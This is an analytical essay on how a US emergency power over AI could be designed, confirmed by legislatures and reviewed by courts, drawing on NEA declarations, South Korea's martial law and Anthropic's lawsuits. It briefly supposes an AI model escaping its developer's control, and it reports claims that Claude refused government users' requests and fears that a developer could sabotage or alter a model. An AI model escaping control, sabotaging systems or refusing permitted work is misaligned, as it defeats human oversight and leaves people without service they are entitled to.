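Germany added its emergency rules to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1968, with the abuse of the Weimar president's Article 48 powers in mind. They require cross-party support, but they apply to armed attack, so they would not cover an accident at an AI lab. Britain's act would cover an AI emergency better, because its definition of an emergency includes disruption to health services, communications and the supply of money.

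British ministers have never made emergency regulations under that act, even in the 2020 pandemic. They imposed the first lockdown under a public health law with looser approval rules, and the House of Commons did not approve it until nearly six weeks after it began. A strict confirmation rule can therefore push a government to use a different power with a weaker rule. In the United States, a secretary whose AI order needed a vote within seven days might go back to export letters.

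France requires parliament to vote by a deadline, but this has not kept emergencies short. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended it five more times and wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law before the last extension ran out in 2017. Each vote was lawful and on time, but members who feared blame for the next attack had little reason to vote no.

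### How fast legislatures have acted

South Korea is the strongest counterexample to the usual objection that legislatures are too slow to confirm an emergency. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so members hurried to the building before the security forces could shut them out. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* describes the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreaming his journey and urging citizens to help members get inside.

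Soldiers smashed windows to enter South Korea's National Assembly while staff piled furniture against the doors. Members shouted at the speaker to hurry, and he urged patience (To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*). Of the Assembly's 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and all of them voted to lift martial law less than three hours after President Yoon declared it (The Diplomat's *South Korean President Lifts Martial Law, Now Faces Looming Impeachment*, 2024). Yoon complied at 4:30 a.m.

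Few AI emergencies would offer such good conditions. The Assembly has one chamber, many members were in Seoul, the opposition held a majority, and nobody needed a technical briefing to know what had happened. Even so, lifting martial law took 151 votes, and it would have stayed in force if soldiers had kept 40 more members out. If martial law ended automatically unless the legislature approved it, a president would gain nothing by sending soldiers to stop the vote. On the second anniversary, Lee, now president, was still promising to add safeguards to the constitution, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026).

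Congress has also moved quickly in a crisis. It declared war on Japan in a day, and it voted to authorize force on 14 September 2001, three days after the September 11 attacks. Canaparo and Larkin give the interval as 14 days, which appears to be a confusion with the date.

Congress has acted much more slowly when the president's party resisted. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the House and Senate did not both vote to halt the war until June, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. It was the Senate's tenth vote on the subject, and the absence of two Republicans helped it pass (Roll Call, *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran*, 2026). Because Congress had used a concurrent resolution, the White House replied that the vote had no legal force, relying on the same principle as *Chadha* (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). In September,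 with both absent Republicans back, another concurrent resolution failed in the Senate by 49 to 50 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026).

Congress took longer still to vote on the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. The Senate voted to end it in April 2025, two months after Trump declared it, but the House did not vote until February 2026, after three Republicans helped defeat another ban on such votes.

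Debate took little of the time in these cases. Legislatures acted within days when most members agreed there was a crisis, or when a rule put the government at a disadvantage if it waited. They took months when leaders could block a vote without consequences. But even a vote in under three hours would be too slow to stop software that spreads in minutes, so an official would have to sign the first order.

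The more serious timing problem may be that an AI order ends before anyone votes on it. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a 30-day deadline would not have forced a vote even if it had applied. Something similar happened in Canada in 2022, when the cabinet invoked the Emergencies Act against truckers protesting COVID rules. Banks froze protesters' accounts and police cleared the capital's streets before the House of Commons confirmed the emergency, by 185 to 151, a week after it began. The government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted, and a federal judge later ruled that the emergency had been unlawful. A deadline of about seven days would suit AI better than 30, because the order would usually still be in force.

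### Secret and technical evidence

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, and either chamber can meet in closed session, so secrecy does not rule out a vote. But members may not study the evidence. Before the October 2002 votes on the Iraq war, they could read a classified intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. The estimate was badly wrong, but its full text included dissents from some agencies, which might have made members more cautious.

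Few members of Congress could judge for themselves whether an escaped AI model can be contained. Representatives Obernolte and Lieu, who wrote the two House emergency bills, both have degrees in computing, but they are exceptions. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions.

These are good reasons not to let Congress decide the technical facts. If CAISI had to send its findings directly to Congress, members could start from its estimate of the danger and vote only on whether that danger justified the losses. But the estimate might still be wrong or disputed, and members would then probably trust the experts whose conclusion suited their party.

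### Party loyalty

American votes on emergencies mostly follow party lines. In the border vote, 41 of the 53 Republican senators supported the president, and most of them were voting to let him spend money Congress had refused him. Minutes before the House finished voting on the Canadian tariffs, Trump threatened primary challenges against Republicans who opposed him, according to a Politico report reproduced by Rep. Neal's office (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* reports that some House Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs voted for them anyway, because a veto was certain and opposing them would achieve nothing.

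A deadline would change that calculation, since each vote would count, but it would not remove the pressure. A president whose party controlled both chambers would usually win. Under divided government, the risk is instead that Congress rejects a justified order. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president, and some might refuse to confirm such an order because they do not trust his administration with it. A confirmation rule is therefore most effective against false alarms when the opposition controls at least one chamber, but that is also when it is most likely to cut short the response to a real emergency.

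Congress could require support from both parties, as Germany's two-thirds rule does in practice. That may be realistic for a short AI order that exempts hospitals, because neither party gains much from letting a dangerous model spread. But a high threshold also lets a minority party defeat an order for reasons unrelated to AI.

### When members cannot meet

An AI emergency might stop a legislature from meeting, for instance by disrupting flights or communications. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, if an attack or other emergency made Congress physically unable to convene, the 30 days would not begin until it convened. This exception keeps the declaration of a real emergency from lapsing because members are stranded, but it also lets a president act without a time limit while Congress cannot meet. The bill does not say who decides whether Congress is unable to convene.

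Remote voting might avoid this problem. During the pandemic, the House let members vote without coming to the floor. But members would vote over networks that the escaped model might have entered, and a disputed result could be worse than a late one.

If Germany's Bundestag cannot meet in time, a Joint Committee of 48 decides in its place by a two-thirds majority. The committee has 32 Bundestag members, shared among the parties in proportion to their seats, and 16 Bundesrat members. No member may belong to the federal government. A committee of this size could stay on call and receive secret evidence more easily than the 535 members of Congress. Congress could not give one of its committees this power by ordinary statute, because under *Chadha* a committee's vote cannot have legal force outside Congress. It could still require officials to brief a small group from both parties within hours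 of an order.

### The invented case

On the Friday the lab calls, three weeks before the election, most members of Congress are probably at home campaigning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could sign the first order that night, and Congress would receive notice but no vote. If the president declared an emergency instead, and the ARTICLE ONE Act were law, the 30 days Congress has to approve it would end about nine days after the election. The act's recall procedure would not guarantee an earlier vote, because the Speaker and the Senate majority leader would need both minority leaders to agree to bring members back. Members could therefore delay the vote until after the election, when voters could no longer punish them for it.

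Suppose Congress had instead written a seven-day deadline into the FRONTIER Act. Officials could brief the leaders of both parties on Saturday, when the first test results might arrive, and members could return early the next week. By the following Friday, members would know much more than the Secretary knew when signing, including whether the copies had spread. They could approve an order that kept hospitals running, or let it lapse and allow the lab to reconnect. The decision would come two weeks before the election, and members who opposed the president would have to choose whether to risk sharing the blame for an outage or for an escape.

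If the president opposed issuing an order, the legislature would have nothing to confirm, and a bill to shut the model down would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to survive a veto.

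## The case against any AI emergency power

All the designs discussed so far would create an emergency power over AI and entrust it to someone. Some critics would rather Congress did not create this power. They think the choice of certifier matters less than the power's supporters suppose, because officials will find other uses for any power they have.

The warning that applies most directly to AI comes from Kevin Frazier's Cato Institute post *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026). He argues that growing concern about catastrophic or existential risks from AI could make emergency powers seem normal to both state and federal officials before any emergency has occurred. He does not deny that one could occur, and his *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) studies how state governments could keep working after one.

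The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued that the June 2026 order against Anthropic gave this and every later administration a tool to use against any inconvenient lab without having to show harm. President Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

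Few of these critics want to abolish emergency powers. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many of these powers near-blank checks but propose limiting them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Someone who accepts emergency powers for hurricanes can still oppose a new one for AI, on the grounds that officials declare emergencies for convenience, that the emergencies then last for years, and that ordinary law can deal with the dangers of AI.

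### The border, energy and tariff declarations

The 2019 border declaration is the easiest to judge because Trump described his own motive. The official reason was a security and humanitarian crisis at the southern border, but Goitein points out that unlawful crossings were then close to a 40-year low. Trump said he could have built the wall over a longer period: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." The declaration let him use what Healy calls an obscure Reagan-era statute on military construction to move billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated for other purposes. Congress tried twice to end the emergency and failed, and Biden ended it in January 2021.

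Trump reinstated the border emergency declaration on 20 January 2025, citing an "invasion" by migrants, although crossings had been falling for a year. He later announced that the invasion was over. Weeks after that, he used the declaration to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land along the border to the Defense Department, which Goitein says would otherwise have required approval from Congress.

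On the same day in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. The United States was the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas, and the administration was also trying to stop new wind power. Diamond reports that Trump's hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity in 2025, enough to power almost ten million homes. Federal agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants from retiring and to scale back environmental reviews.

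Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. The war with Iran began about seven weeks later and disrupted energy markets. In April, he signed five determinations under the Defense Production Act that drew on the declaration. The existing declaration may have saved some time, but he could have signed a new one in a day.

Trump also declared six emergencies between February 2025 and January 2026 that he used to impose or threaten tariffs. The stated grounds included drugs arriving from Canada and China, the situation at the Mexican border, and Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The broadest of the six, in April 2025, concerned the trade deficit. The declaration's title describes the deficits as "large and persistent", which is hard to reconcile with a sudden crisis. Trump used it to tax imports from nearly every country, and Reason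 (2025) put the cost to Americans at $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion over ten years.

The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and Trump withdrew the tariffs he had imposed under it. But the ruling left the trade-deficit emergency in place, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation notes, and he renewed it in March.

### How much of the record fits

Other presidents declared emergencies over events that were plainly sudden. Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. George H. W. Bush declared one on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, and George W. Bush declared one three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Obama declared one during the 2009 flu pandemic, and Trump over COVID in March 2020.

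Presidents have sometimes used even real crises to pursue other goals. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush used an emergency declaration to suspend a law that sets minimum wages on federal construction projects, which was not clearly a priority for flood victims. Joe Biden tried to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt under the COVID emergency.

The 91 declarations on the Brennan Center's list up to June 2026 fall into five groups.

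| Declarations | Number | Does the charge of convenience fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Border (2019 and 2025) and energy (2025) | 3 | Yes; each let the president avoid Congress on a domestic policy |
| Emergencies Trump used for tariffs | 6 | Yes, though some also concerned real foreign disputes |
| "Continuation of Export Control Regulations" | 6 | Partly; Congress had let the export law expire |
| Other declarations using IEEPA, mostly for sanctions | 70 | Partly; many concerned lasting disputes, but some answered sudden events |
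| Other declarations that did not rely on IEEPA | 6 | No; each followed a sudden event |

The charge that presidents invent emergencies to get around Congress therefore fits nine of the 91 declarations, or about a tenth. All nine date from 2019 or later, and eight are among the eleven that Trump made in the first 17 months of his second term. The milder charge that presidents use the word "emergency" for lasting problems fits most of the 91. But that is weak evidence of pretext, because presidents have openly used IEEPA as a general sanctions law since 1977 and Congress has largely accepted this.

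The numbers support Goitein's view that a custom of restraint broke down with the 2019 border declaration. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, while Trump declared nine in eight months.

She may be slightly too kind to earlier presidents. The six export-control declarations, the first from 1983, kept in force regulations that Congress had failed to renew. The Brennan Center has also found that both Obama and Trump cited nonexistent economic crises to reduce pay raises for federal workers. These were small matters compared with a border wall, but they show that presidents were using emergency powers for non-emergencies before 2019.

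The problem extends to both parties. *Partisan Emergencies* (2025) recounts that after the border declaration, some Democrats urged Biden to declare an emergency over climate change and others wanted him to use emergency powers to protect access to abortion. The climate proposal had 62 cosponsors in the House. Biden did not adopt it, though John Kerry, his former climate envoy, said the administration had been "very close" to doing so. Justice Neil Gorsuch has complained of a situation in which "everything is an emergency", according to Somin's *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (2026). A loosely defined AI power would probably attract similar requests. For example, a president could invoke it over a chatbot's political answers.

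### Emergencies that outlast their causes

Somin (2026), in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*, quotes the Brennan Center's count of 51 emergencies in force in October, the oldest 47 years old. At least 24 have lasted more than ten years. The center argues that when a problem persists for generations, Congress can address it through ordinary lawmaking.

Most of these emergencies last because the president can renew them under the NEA with only a notice. Emergencies have ended quickly when the president wanted them to. The Katrina declaration lasted less than two months, and the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The length of American emergencies is therefore a good argument against an AI emergency power that uses the NEA's renewal rule or, like the AI Kill Switch Act, allows orders without an end date. It is a weaker argument against orders that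 expire automatically.

Opponents can answer that Congress also meant the NEA to keep emergencies short, yet the number in force has risen from four to 51. A future Congress could lengthen the 45-day limit in an AI law, or any other time limit, after one frightening incident.

### Whether ordinary law is enough

Police and courts already have powers that could help in an AI emergency. In April 2021 a federal court in Houston authorized the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers that hackers had compromised through Microsoft's email software. The FBI did not need the owners' consent, and nobody had to declare an emergency.

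In the hypothetical case, agents could ask a judge for a similar warrant on Friday night and start deleting copies of the escaped model from U.S. servers. This might work better than either House bill, because a warrant can reach servers that an order to the lab might not. The judge would also rule on particular computers and a suspected crime, which leaves less room for a political finding than a declaration about AI in general.

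But a warrant would not reach servers abroad. It would also do little against a lab that kept running a dangerous model on its own computers, since the lab might not have committed a crime. Prosecutors could look for a law the lab had broken and ask a court to order it to stop, but the argument over whether any law applied might take too long to prevent harm.

Licensing could close this gap without an emergency power by letting a regulator keep a dangerous model from running. But many opponents of emergency powers also dislike licensing. R Street objected to the June order partly because it amounted to the mandatory clearance that Executive Order 14409 had ruled out. Critics who reject both have to rely on criminal law, lawsuits and the lab's cooperation. Those may be enough for most incidents, but not if a lab refused to stop a model that was about to cause a disaster, which is the case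 for which supporters want the power.

A government may wrongly assume that ordinary law has failed. Healy argues that Canada could have cleared the truckers' protest in 2022 by conventional means, without emergency powers. A statute could guard against this by requiring the certifier to explain in writing why a warrant, a lawsuit or a request to the company would not work in time.

### Improvised powers and political refusals

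The June order is the best answer to the critics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had no AI emergency power, so he used export law, which fitted the problem badly. R Street predicts that officials will use this tool again, which also weakens the critics' case. Without an AI power, presidents and secretaries will still have export letters, IEEPA and informal pressure, none of which Congress designed for AI. Refusing to create a certifier would prevent abuse only if Congress also narrowed those laws. Healy has suggested barring the use of IEEPA against Americans, but a president would have little reason to sign such a bill.

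This answer holds only for a statute that replaces the improvised powers. The FRONTIER Act would only partly replace them, because its limits apply to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence instead, so a secretary could probably still send one like it. If an AI law allowed that, officials could choose whichever power had the weaker safeguards, and the critics would be right that the law had only added another power.

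Supporters also reply that a certifier can abuse the power by refusing, for political reasons, to use it. Even a complete list of declarations, such as the Brennan Center's, omits the emergencies that presidents chose to ignore, so it will always make false alarms look like the main danger. Having no certifier would be equivalent to setting the threshold for certifying above 100 percent in the formula for false alarms and missed emergencies, which would guarantee a missed emergency whenever ordinary law fell short.

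That is a sound objection to relying on the record alone, but a poor argument for giving the power to the president, because a president who refuses to certify an emergency leaves the public as exposed as if the power did not exist. The objection supports letting someone else start the process too, such as a panel or a testing institute whose warning an official must answer.

Another defense is that good safeguards can separate proper uses from abuses. The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos make this argument generally in "Emergency Powers for Good". Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, read it as an argument for abusing the powers in a good cause. Chachko and Linos replied in Notice & Comment, a law blog, that they were proposing a test for courts in stable democracies, where judges actively review emergency measures and clear sunset provisions limit them. The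 defense is reasonable under those conditions, but the NEA does not meet the sunset condition, because a president can renew a declaration indefinitely.

At least eight declarations answered sudden events, compared with the nine that avoided Congress. If an AI power produced a similar mix, with about one abuse for each proper use, it would be worth having only if a timely order in a real emergency prevented more harm than an abuse caused. A power to suspend one model for a few weeks, with exemptions for hospitals, could plausibly pass that test, because an abuse would do limited damage and an escaped model might do a great deal. An AI declaration under the NEA probably could not, since it would also make many powers unrelated to AI available. The critics therefore have a strong case against a general AI emergency declaration, but a weaker one against a narrow power that expires automatically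 and prevents the use of improvised powers.

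## Whether courts can check an emergency finding

An emergency power over AI stays narrow only if someone enforces its limits, which in the United States is mostly the job of federal judges. A company that challenges an emergency order can ask a judge to decide whether an emergency exists, whether the statute allows the measure the official chose, or whether the official's stated reason is the real one. In the invented case, the lab might argue that its model never escaped, that the law does not cover unreleased models, or that the Commerce Secretary acted because the president dislikes the lab. Judges usually avoid deciding whether an emergency exists and rule on what the statute allows. They sometimes examine motives, with inconsistent results.

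### Whether an emergency exists

The Supreme Court once treated the existence of an emergency as something a judge could determine. Congress imposed rent control on Washington, D.C., in 1919 because of a wartime housing shortage, and later extended the law, finding that the emergency continued. When the owners of an apartment building sued, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, and that a court "is not at liberty to shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" about the facts. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to determine what housing conditions had been. Congress itself had made the finding, so even a legislature's certification is not automatically beyond review.

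Judges have seldom followed this example with presidential emergencies. No federal court is known to have overturned a declaration under the National Emergencies Act on the ground that no emergency existed. The act does not define an emergency. Many modern statutes also make the use of a power depend on the president's judgment rather than on the facts themselves. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries under a law that applies whenever the president "finds" that letting certain foreigners in would harm the national interest. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this law "exudes deference to the President in every clause" and doubted that judges should examine how persuasive the president's reasons were.

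Canadian judges have gone further. Canada's Emergencies Act defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians or the country's security and that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. To declare the kind of emergency it used against the truckers' protest in 2022, the cabinet also needed reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence for a political or similar purpose. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the cabinet had not met these conditions. Police had already used ordinary criminal law to clear a blockade at Coutts, Alberta, where they found weapons, and he saw no evidence of a similar threat elsewhere. He also held that some of the measures violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his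 ruling in January 2026.

The Canadian case also shows how uncertain such a judgment can be. Mosley admitted that he might have agreed with the cabinet if he had been at the table. A public inquiry, which the act requires after every emergency, had concluded in 2023 that the cabinet met the legal threshold, but the judge who led it reached that conclusion reluctantly and said that reasonable people could disagree. Mosley's ruling came 23 months after the nine-day emergency, too late to help the protesters whose bank accounts the government had frozen, but it showed future cabinets that courts can enforce the act's definition of an emergency.

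### What the statute allows

American judges are more willing to rule on what a statute allows than on whether an emergency exists, because interpreting laws is their ordinary work and rarely requires secret evidence. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency did not let the education secretary cancel debts. The Court did not decide whether the pandemic still counted as an emergency.

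The Court took the same approach in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a challenge to the tariffs President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the sanctions law. The justices held, six to three, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. On that reading, IEEPA tariffs would be unlawful in any emergency, so the majority did not need to decide whether the trade deficit or drug smuggling qualified as an emergency.

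In May 2025 the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, had come closer to examining the facts in a related lawsuit. IEEPA lets a president act only to "deal with" the declared threat. The judges held that tariffs on Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods did not deal with drug smuggling, because they only put pressure on those governments. Under this approach, a court checks whether a measure addresses the danger without deciding whether the danger is real. This would suit AI cases well, since the lab in the invented case could argue that shutting down its services for hospitals would do nothing about copies on other companies' servers.

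A ruling on statutory authority protects a company only if the statute is narrow or the official has misread it. Lawyers doubted the legal basis for the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models because export law was such a poor fit. If Congress clearly authorized shutdowns, the main disputes would be about the evidence and the official's motives.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned the census. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask everyone in the country about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the Constitution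 allowed the question and that the evidence could have supported a decision to ask it, but it ruled against Ross by five votes to four because his stated reason was contrived. The administration then dropped the question.

A year earlier, in the travel case, the challengers had stronger evidence of a hidden motive, since Trump had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The Court considered those statements but upheld the policy because it could plausibly rest on security concerns, which several agencies had reviewed.

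The two cases differ partly because the president made one decision and a department head made the other. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law people usually use to challenge federal agencies, requires agencies to give reasons and lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act does not cover the president. If Congress wants judges to examine the grounds for an AI emergency, it therefore has some reason to have a secretary certify it. The president could still be the real decision-maker, as two lawsuits by Anthropic illustrate.

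### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Both lawsuits arose from Anthropic's refusal to allow the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the service.

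On 27 February, about an hour after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. On 9 March Anthropic sued over each designation in a different court, because one of the statutes sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit).

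| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or otherwise "manipulate" covered technology |
| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute before the decision | Required before the decision, unless national security is urgent |
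| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| First ruling | Designation blocked after 17 days | Request to suspend it refused after 30 days |
| Judgment | Designation unlawful, after 171 days | Designation upheld by two votes to one, after 200 days |

Both statutes require a written determination that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

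Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that nobody had applied such a designation to an American company before. She added that the department was free to stop using Claude and find another supplier.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, after the government had handed over its official record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday,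 and Michael's memorandum was dated the following Monday. Neither the memorandum nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed any less intrusive measures.

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version, although the department tests each new version before use. The day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael had emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

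Lin accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but found no stated basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She cited the census case and concluded that the government's reasons appeared to be a pretext. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that an openly stated contract position did not make a company an "adversary" under the statute.

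On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's other challenge in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. They said the dispute had left the department unsure that the model would work as needed.

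Lin had drawn different conclusions from the same incidents. The refusals she examined occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation concerned an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor, and the company's chief executive had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

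The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. The CCIA article *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean simply operating or controlling something skillfully. On that reading, the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but the quotations support its account of the split.

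The judges also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording does not explain. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had asked whether the evidence supported the government's explanation, while the appeals judges gave more weight to the department's right to make the judgment.

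Lin's approach is the more useful check on an emergency finding, because a judge who looks only for a plausible security reason will rarely detect a false one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but reasonably objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty may justify replacing the supplier without justifying the claim that it is a saboteur.

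The California judgment did not lift the other designation, which remained in force throughout the D.C. Circuit case. The appeals judges refused to suspend it in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

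### The suit over the June order

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June export controls in federal court in Washington a week before the government lifted the last of them. No ruling in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* appears to have been published by early December 2026. Judges usually dismiss a case once the challenged order has ended, although they can make an exception when the order ended too soon to be fully litigated and the same plaintiff is likely to be affected again.

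Legion had a substantial argument that using a model over the internet does not "release" its technology to the user. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the export bureau's 2016 rule did not treat potential access alone as a release. The export ban on releases to foreigners within the United States also excludes software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it questions far more efficiently than an engineer can recover code from software.

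The 2018 export law would have limited court review even if the controls had stayed in place. It exempts decisions made under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let judges set aside arbitrary action. Challengers must therefore rely mainly on the Constitution or show that the department clearly exceeded its powers. The official record that helped Anthropic in California might never have reached a judge.

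Time would have been a problem too. The fastest ruling in either Anthropic lawsuit came 17 days after filing, and the June controls lasted 18 days. A company that sued on the day it received the letter and won just as quickly would have been free of the controls only one day early.

### A proposed test for courts

In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos propose a different test for "transformative" emergency measures, which change society permanently instead of trying to restore it. They argue that courts should uphold such a measure only if it has broad support across party lines and does not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. The usual requirements of a severe crisis, a clear procedure and time limits would remain, but broad consensus would replace the requirement that the measure be necessary and proportionate.

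Chachko and Linos apply the test to three American cases. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's student debt plan both fail. George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes, because Bush, President-elect Obama and the Democratic leaders of Congress all supported it.

Schmidt and Kimbrell think this example undermines the test. The Senate had voted down a rescue for car makers, and many Republicans opposed one, so a judge could find consensus for the measure only by ignoring that opposition. They also argue that agreement produced by fear soon fades, while a transformative measure remains. In their view, legislation is already a stricter test of consensus. Chachko and Linos answer that they also require time limits and protection for vulnerable groups precisely because agreement can be driven by fear. However, a time limit is hard to reconcile with a measure meant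 to bring lasting change.

The test's one practical advantage for AI is that a judge could find out over a weekend whether opposition leaders supported an order, but could not easily find out whether an escaped model was dangerous. But the test would do little to catch a mistake, because leaders of both parties may have seen the same faulty evidence. A short order to contain one model would also not be transformative, since it would try to restore normal conditions. The test fits a lasting ban on automated AI research better, but Congress would have time to debate such a ban as an ordinary law.

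### What an AI statute would need

Judges could test an emergency finding more easily if the law defined an emergency by objective facts. If the law applied whenever the Secretary "finds" a danger, a court might do little more than confirm that the Secretary had signed a finding. A judge could ask for evidence if the law required reasonable grounds to believe that a model was running outside its developer's control. After the Anthropic rulings, Congress should also state whether a company's motives matter, and rule out contract disputes and public criticism as grounds for an order. The FRONTIER Act's figures for deaths and property damage are a good start, but its test still depends largely on a forecast, and judges tend to defer to officials' forecasts.

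The written record would matter as much as the definition. The official should record the evidence, any technical disagreement and the milder measures considered, before signing or within a few days. Judges could then compare the explanation with the dates and documents, as Lin did. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent this. In cases about foreign terrorist groups and alleged Chinese military companies, the D.C. Circuit already expects the government to show its unclassified evidence before acting, unless it can justify the urgency.

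The AI Kill Switch Act sets no date for a court to rule, so even a well-documented order might outlast its purpose before a judge ruled on it. Courts can move quickly. In 1971 the dispute over newspapers' publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, went from the first lawsuit to a Supreme Court decision in 15 days. Federal surveillance law sets a deadline for seeking court approval. The attorney general can approve emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If Congress adapted this rule, an AI order would lapse after a week unless a judge found that the record supported it.

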